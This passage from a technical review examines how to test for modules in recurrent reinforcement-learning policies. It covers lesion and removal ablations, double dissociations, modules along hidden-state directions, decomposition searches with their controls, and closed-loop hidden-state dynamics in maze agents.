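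At the point where the modules appeared, returns had fallen by about 12% on the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8% on the key task, and the networks had roughly a tenth of their original parameters or fewer. Soligo and colleagues applied the same penalty to Pong, where the paddle moves along only one axis. A policy with as few as 37 parameters could win every point, but it formed a single module. Although the penalty always favoured sparse connections, separate modules appeared only when the task had separable parts.

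### Modules that act as a drain

Modules that are visible in the wiring may not have the function their position suggests. The two latent modules in the pole-balancing networks of *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning* were meant to carry internal state, but they could not run the policy without the controller's direct connections to the action modules. Two further ablations showed what the latent modules contributed.

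Each neuron in these networks divides a fixed total output among its targets. If an experimenter deletes some of those targets, their share of the output can either be lost or go to the remaining targets, and the two have different effects.

In the first ablation, which the paper calls a lesion, the researchers cut the latent modules' outgoing connections. The controller still sent the latent modules their usual share, but the signal went no further. This tests whether the rest of the network needs anything that the latent modules send. In the second, called removal, they disconnected the latent modules completely, and the controller's whole output went to the action modules. If a fraction $T_a$ of the output originally went to an action module and a fraction $\ell$ to the latent modules, the action module's new share is

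$$T'_a = \frac{T_a}{1-\ell}$$

For example, if the latent modules receive 60% of the controller's output, removing them makes the signal to each action module 2.5 times as strong, whereas a lesion leaves that signal unchanged.

The researchers tested four neuron models, training 20 networks for each combination of neuron model and wiring method. The table shows the median change in return for the networks whose learning rule encouraged modular wiring.

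| Neuron model | Lesion (output lost) | Removal (output redirected) |
|---|---|---|
| flow, without spikes | −3 | −206 |
| branching | +47 | −118 |
| quadratic integrate-and-fire | 0 | −31 |
| leaky integrate-and-fire | +2 | −112 |

Cutting the latent modules' output did almost no harm, and in the branching networks it helped, but removing the modules themselves lowered returns in every case. Across all the networks, removal raised the action modules' share of the signal from 0.08–0.49 to 0.57–0.80. The latent modules therefore worked mainly by drawing signal away from the action modules, which kept their input at the level the policy was trained for. Running only the removal test could easily have led an experimenter to conclude that the latent modules passed on essential information.

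In the flow networks, lesioning one latent module lowered the return by 77 and lesioning the other lowered it by 117, but lesioning both lowered it by only 3. The researchers suggest that the two modules' small outputs balance each other, so removing one leaves the other unopposed. Testing each module alone therefore makes it look necessary, even though the policy performs almost as well without both.

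The researchers also tested networks built without connections from the latent modules to the action modules. The lesion changed nothing in those networks, but that follows from the design and adds no evidence.

In policies that use layer normalisation, zeroing a few very active units can strengthen the others' signals, because the layer is rescaled according to the mean and spread of all its activations. An experimenter can check for this by fixing the scale at its value in the intact network and repeating the ablation. This doesn't happen automatically in a standard LSTM, which doesn't hold its units' total output constant.

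### What a claim of modularity needs

A study should name the functions before it looks for groups. It should then measure each function in a condition that depends on that function and as little as possible on the others. Lan and colleagues did this by allowing only one kind of action at a time. Baseline performance on each function must also be high enough to drop measurably, or ablating any group will seem to leave that function intact.

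If researchers find the groups with a clustering search, they should run the same search on random or untrained networks of the same size and compare the scores. They should also report whether they grouped units by wiring, activity or effect, and test the groups on episodes they didn't use to find them.

Random groups $R$ of the same size, and preferably with similar activity, make the lesion test stricter. Let $D(A,1)$ be the harm that lesioning group $A$ does to function 1. For $A$ to be a module for function 1, the results should satisfy

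$$D(A,1) > D(R,1) \quad\text{and}\quad D(A,2) < D(R,2)$$

and group $B$ should show the reverse. Both differences should be large compared with the variation between random groups, and $D(A,2)$ should be small in absolute terms as well. To claim that the network is divided into modules, and not just that its most extreme units are specialised, the study also needs to show that the effects change abruptly at the edge of the group.

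Lesioning both groups together tests whether they are independent. If $B$ plays no part in function 1, lesioning $A$ and $B$ should harm function 1 about as much as lesioning $A$ alone. Much greater harm would mean that $B$ had been compensating for the loss of $A$, and much less harm would suggest that the two groups balance each other, as the latent modules did.

The timing of the lesions also matters, because Béna and Goodman found that specialisation in their recurrent networks changed from step to step as information passed between modules. A group might be separate while the agent gathers information but mixed with others when it acts, so the experimenter should lesion it at different stages of an episode as well as throughout.

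A policy can fail these tests and still have modules, because two functions can use the same units in different combinations. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports strong double dissociations between such combinations in recurrent networks trained on several cognitive tasks. Tests on individual units did not detect these dissociations.

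## Modules that lie along directions rather than single units

Two functions can share all of a policy's hidden units and still be separate if each depends on a different weighted sum of those units. Each set of weights defines a direction in the hidden state. An experimenter can remove a direction much as they would a unit, and the two tests can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same network is modular.

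### One function in the sum, another in the difference

Suppose a driving agent has two hidden units. The signal $a$ is 1 for "steer left" and −1 for "steer right", and the signal $b$ is 1 for "brake" and −1 for "keep going". The units hold

$$h_1 = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{a-b}{2}$$

Steering depends on the sum of the units, which equals $a$, and braking depends on their difference, which equals $b$. To remove a direction $u$ of length 1, the experimenter subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

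$$h' = h - (u\cdot h)\,u$$

For the sum, $u$ is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and the hidden state becomes $(b/2, -b/2)$. The sum is now zero and the difference is still $b$. The table is for the case where all four combinations of signals are equally common and the agent guesses when it reads zero.

| Removed | Steering correct | Braking correct |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 100% | 100% |
| unit 1 | 75% | 75% |
| unit 2 | 75% | 75% |
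| sum direction | 50% | 100% |
| difference direction | 100% | 50% |

Removing either unit harms both functions equally, so testing units would reveal no modules. Removing directions instead gives a perfect double dissociation. Anyone claiming that a policy has no modules therefore has to specify the axes they tested.

### Why single units may still be special

If no part of a network acted on its units separately, the units would be an arbitrary choice of axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) makes this point about a small feedforward model, whose hidden activations can rotate without any change in behaviour as long as the weights rotate too. The same algebra works for a linear recurrent network with recurrent weights $R$, input weights $W$ and output weights $V$. For any rotation matrix $O$, the replacements

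$$h \to Oh, \qquad R \to ORO^\top, \qquad W \to OW, \qquad V \to VO^\top$$

leave every action unchanged, although they can turn a network with one function per unit into one whose units all mix several functions.

Applying a function such as $\tanh$ to each unit separately removes this freedom, because rotating the units before the function gives a different result from rotating them afterwards. In an LSTM or GRU, one can still renumber the units, or reverse a unit's sign along with the signs of its weights, but neither change mixes units.

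Gates give a policy a practical reason to keep functions in separate units. Suppose the driving agent needs to forget the braking signal and remember the steering signal. If the forget gates keep fractions $f_1$ and $f_2$ of the two units, the sum becomes

$$f_1h_1 + f_2h_2 = \frac{f_1+f_2}{2}\,a + \frac{f_1-f_2}{2}\,b$$

If the gates on the two units have equal values, both signals fade together, and if the values differ, some of the braking signal mixes into the steering signal. If each unit carried only one signal, closing one gate would remove that signal and leave the other unchanged. An LSTM could also correct the mixing by writing new content to both units, so the gates make it convenient, but not necessary, to keep the signals in separate units.

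Units that cannot be negative create a stronger pressure for perpendicular directions to use separate units. Two directions are perpendicular when the products of their weights add up to zero. If no weight is negative, every product must be zero, so the directions cannot share a unit. If negative weights are allowed, perpendicular directions can share units, as $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ do. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, give this kind of explanation for a pattern they found in networks trained with supervised learning on 15 cognitive tasks. They compared 48 combinations of design settings, with three networks for each. When units could not be negative, most were active in only some parts of some tasks. In $\tanh$ networks, activity was spread more evenly over the units, but similar groups of computations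 were still present along directions that did not match single units.

A limit on total activity adds to the pressure. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu et al., 2024) analyses units that must stay non-negative while using as little energy as possible. Suppose two uncorrelated variables each range from −1 to 1. A unit that encodes one of them needs a constant of 1 to stay non-negative, and a unit that encodes their sum needs a constant of 2 if both variables can be −1 at the same time. Energy grows with the square of the constant, so the mixed unit uses 4 and two separate units use $1+1=2$. But if the sum never falls below −1 in the training data, the mixed unit needs a constant of only 1 and uses less energy than two separate units.

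The training environment can therefore determine whether single units mix variables. Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to output their own position and their displacement from a reward. The networks used separate units for the two variables as long as some rooms had randomly placed rewards. When every room had its reward in one of two fixed places, the units mixed the two variables.

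Neither argument about non-negative units applies directly to LSTM and GRU policies, whose hidden units can be negative. Their gates still act on each unit separately, and the vector and transition units in the LSTM navigation agents show that such policies can develop some specialised units. A function that acts on each unit separately makes the unit axes special, but according to *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), activity may cluster along these axes or avoid them. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) concludes that the choice of axes matters but that a network can reach the same accuracy with more than one choice.

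### Units, rotations and general linear maps

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* tests for modules along three increasingly flexible kinds of axes. The method multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, $z = Qh$, and divides the result into a part for task A, a part for task B and a remainder. In a unit decomposition, $Q$ only reorders the units. In an orthogonal decomposition, $Q$ is a rotation, so the new axes are perpendicular. In a linear decomposition, $Q$ can be any invertible matrix, with a limit on how unevenly it stretches different directions.

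A rotation is enough for the sum-and-difference policy, but not for one in which steering depends on $h_1$ and braking on $h_1+h_2$. Removing steering without affecting braking then means moving the hidden state along $(1,-1)$, which leaves the sum unchanged. Removing braking without affecting steering means moving it along $(0,1)$, which leaves $h_1$ unchanged. These directions aren't perpendicular, so no rotation can have both as axes, but a linear decomposition can.

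The networks in the main experiment had 256 units and learned 11 cognitive tasks. In one task, "Anti", the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In another, "DM1", it had to report the stronger of two stimuli. The paper first measures how specialised each unit is by comparing how much its activity varies across trials of the two tasks:

$$\mathrm{FTV}_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_A(h_i)-\mathrm{Var}_B(h_i)}{\mathrm{Var}_A(h_i)+\mathrm{Var}_B(h_i)}$$

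A unit's fractional task variance is 1 if the unit varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0.5 if its variance is three times as large in A as in B. The absolute value was above 0.5 for 74% of units in networks with the softplus function, which keeps activity positive, but for only 30% in $\tanh$ networks.

To find the other decompositions, the researchers searched for a $Q$ such that a linear formula could produce the correct answers to task A from the first part alone, and those to task B from the second part alone. They then ran the network on new trials and set one part to zero at every step, converting back to ordinary hidden units each time so that the effects could spread. The dissociation index summarises the result:

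$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\big(0,\ \text{smaller intended fall} - \text{larger unintended fall}\big)$$

An intended fall is the drop in accuracy on the task that a removal should harm, and an unintended fall is the drop on the task it should spare. Each of the two removals produces one intended fall and one unintended fall.

| Decomposition | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| units, ranked by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
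| orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the $\tanh$ networks, searching for better groups of units raised the index only to 0.08. These networks therefore had separable functions that no tested grouping of units could isolate. In the softplus networks, the units already came close to the best result. The 0.00 could reflect anything from a near miss to severe damage to the wrong task, because the index replaces negative values with zero.

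All of these recurrent networks used supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. They show that modules can lie along directions in a recurrent network, but how often this happens in reinforcement-learning policies can't be determined from these results.

A second experiment used ten $\tanh$ networks that received moving, coloured dots as input and had to report either the motion or the colour, depending on a cue. Linear decompositions separated the two functions, but units and rotations did not. On average, removing the motion part cut accuracy on motion from 87% to 51% and on colour from 87% to 84%. Removing the colour part cut accuracy on colour to 56% and on motion to 85%.

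Removing the remainder lowered accuracy on both tasks to about 72%, so both functions also relied on something outside their own modules. Neither function lay along a single direction. The direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence accounted for about 77% of the variation, as did the equivalent direction for colour, yet removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The index rose as each module grew to about 15 directions and then levelled off.

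### Can a flexible search create modules?

A 256 × 256 matrix has 65,536 entries to adjust, so a search might find a separation that reflects the search more than the network. Testing on 500 new trials per task guards against a $Q$ that works only on the trials used to find it. The procedure still gave the flexible decompositions an advantage. The orthogonal search started from the unit ranking and the linear search from the orthogonal solution. Every 100 rounds, the program estimated how much each removal would harm its intended task and kept the version with the best estimate.

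The best evidence that the search cannot separate every pair of tasks is that it failed to separate DM1 from two variants that share its central comparison, one with an added delay and one with an added cue about which stimuli to use. For these pairs, the highest index in any linear setting was 0.05 in the softplus networks and 0.002 in the $\tanh$ networks.

The paper also reports two null models, but only for the motion-and-colour networks. The learned decompositions had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random matrices with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for searches with shuffled answers. No random or shuffled version matched the learned one for the same network.

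Random directions are a weak control. In a network with 256 units, 15 random perpendicular directions contain about 6% of the activity's variance on average, so removing them will usually do little harm. A stricter control would choose random directions from among those in which the hidden state varies most. Shuffling the answers is better because it repeats the search, but it also removes any relationship for the search to find.

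Neither control shows whether training produced the separation. Motion and colour enter the network through separate inputs, so a network with random recurrent weights might keep them apart too. Researchers could test this by training only the output layer of such a network and repeating the search.

Changing activity along a direction can also affect the output even if the network never uses that direction. Suppose unit $p$ is 1 or −1 depending on a signal but has no outgoing weight, while unit $q$ has a large outgoing weight but never changes. Copying either unit's value from an episode with the opposite signal has no effect on the output. Copying only the component along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ does, because $p$ differs by 2 between the episodes, so both units change by 1 and the new value of $q$ alters the output. The direction seems to carry the signal to the output, although in the intact network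 the signal never reaches the output through either unit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion in language models.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) give a way to detect a related problem, again in language models. They prove that for small changes, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of copying the whole state. So if copying the whole state moves a logit difference by 2 and copying one direction moves it by 6, copying the remaining directions must move it by −4. A search that rewards large effects will tend to select such a direction. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the search target to the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. Researchers can apply the same check to a recurrent policy by copying the entire hidden state from another episode and comparing the effect with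 that of copying only the learned direction. A larger effect from the learned direction is a reason to suspect the search.

### Closed loops and the directions that select them

Li and colleagues provide evidence about directions in agents trained with rewards, although it concerns one function and not separate modules. Their agents settled into closed loops of hidden states when they repeated the same maze or game level without clearing their memory. The loops appeared in plain recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba, a newer design based on state-space layers. They appeared with both PPO, a common gradient-based reinforcement-learning algorithm, and evolution strategies, which improve a policy by testing random variations of its weights.

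Repeated attempts help explain the loops. Once the agent takes the same route every time, its observations repeat. If each step also multiplies the distance between two hidden states by a factor $\lambda < 1$, an attempt of $T$ steps multiplies it by $\lambda^T$. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and $T = 20$, 36% of the distance remains after one attempt and 0.6% after five, so different starting states end up on the same loop.

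Li and colleagues fed one agent a fixed cycle of observations, starting from 100,000 random hidden states. Many of the resulting loops produced actions that would not have led to those observations, so the loops could not have continued in the real maze. Loops were generally stable, but in Bossfight and Bigfish, two games with many moving objects, the hidden state could take much longer to settle after a disturbance.

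Li and colleagues then asked whether similar routes have similar loops, using canonical correlation analysis. This method compares two tables that describe the same cases. Here each case was a route, one table held the average hidden state on its loop, and the other held a map of the route in which squares near the path had high values. The analysis looks for a weighted sum of hidden units and a weighted sum of map squares that rise and fall together as closely as possible across routes:

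$$\rho_1 = \max_{u,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xu,\, Yv)$$

where $X$ is the table of hidden states, $Y$ is the table of maps, and $u$ and $v$ are the weights. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Principal component analysis, by contrast, finds the directions in which the hidden state varies most, whether or not they have anything to do with behaviour.

In trained agents, the first ten pairs all had correlations above 0.7. The researchers also generated random hidden states and adjusted each one to produce the same action as the trained agent. In these random states, the correlations fell sharply after the third pair, so the actions alone cannot explain the trained agents' correlations. However, the random states had no memory of earlier observations, and even an untrained recurrent network would have some. Running an untrained network on the same observations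 would be a fairer comparison.

The last experiment tested whether these directions affect behaviour, using a GRU agent trained on mazes with evolution strategies. Starting with an empty memory, the agent typically took about 250 steps to settle on its best route. The researchers copied a hidden state from a settled loop into the agent, but replaced the values along some directions with random ones.

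| Hidden state at the start | Typical steps to settle on the route |
|---|---|
| empty | 250 |
| copied from the settled loop | 50 |
| copied, keeping only the directions best correlated with behaviour | 50 |
| copied, with only those directions randomised | 250 |

The directions best correlated with behaviour therefore held the information about the route, and randomising the rest did not noticeably delay the agent. Li and colleagues conclude that the other directions are causally irrelevant to the task. The test does not fully support this conclusion, because it changed the hidden state only at the start. If the chosen directions determine which loop the agent enters, the network's own dynamics could restore the others within a few steps, even if the agent needs them throughout. Randomising the others at every step would show whether the agent needs them. The test covers one type of agent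 on one task, and the published procedure does not give the value of $K$, the number of directions kept.

### Counting directions and counting units

If an agent's actions depend on only $k$ hidden units, they depend on at most $k$ directions, but a single direction can involve every unit. *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (Singh, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) describes low-dimensional activity in policies with 64 $\tanh$ units that learned by reinforcement learning to follow a smell to its source. Low-dimensional activity means that the units vary together along a few directions. We can't infer from this how many units affect the actions, or whether directions with little variation also matter.

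A threshold can widen the gap between the two counts. Suppose a logit difference of 4 comes from one direction spread equally over 64 units. Removing the direction lowers the probability of the preferred action from 0.98 to 0.50, while removing any one unit lowers it by only 0.001. At a threshold of 0.01, this policy has one relevant direction and no relevant units. The distributed code in the timing agents might also consist of a few directions spread over many units, and silencing random units could not show this.

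The unit count is more useful than the direction count for shrinking a network by deleting units. In a linear network, having few relevant directions would also help, because a rotation could gather them into a few units. With $\tanh$ or gates, an equivalent network with this property may not exist. Directions are the better target for monitoring or changing one function without disturbing another, since changing whole units may damage both.

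A study can report both the number of directions that matter and, for each direction, the effective number of units, calculated from the absolute values of its weights. The effective number is 2 for the sum direction in the driving agent and 64 for the direction spread equally over 64 units. The study should first put the weights on a common scale, for instance by multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its unit's activity. Otherwise a unit whose activity hardly varies could have a large weight and seem important.
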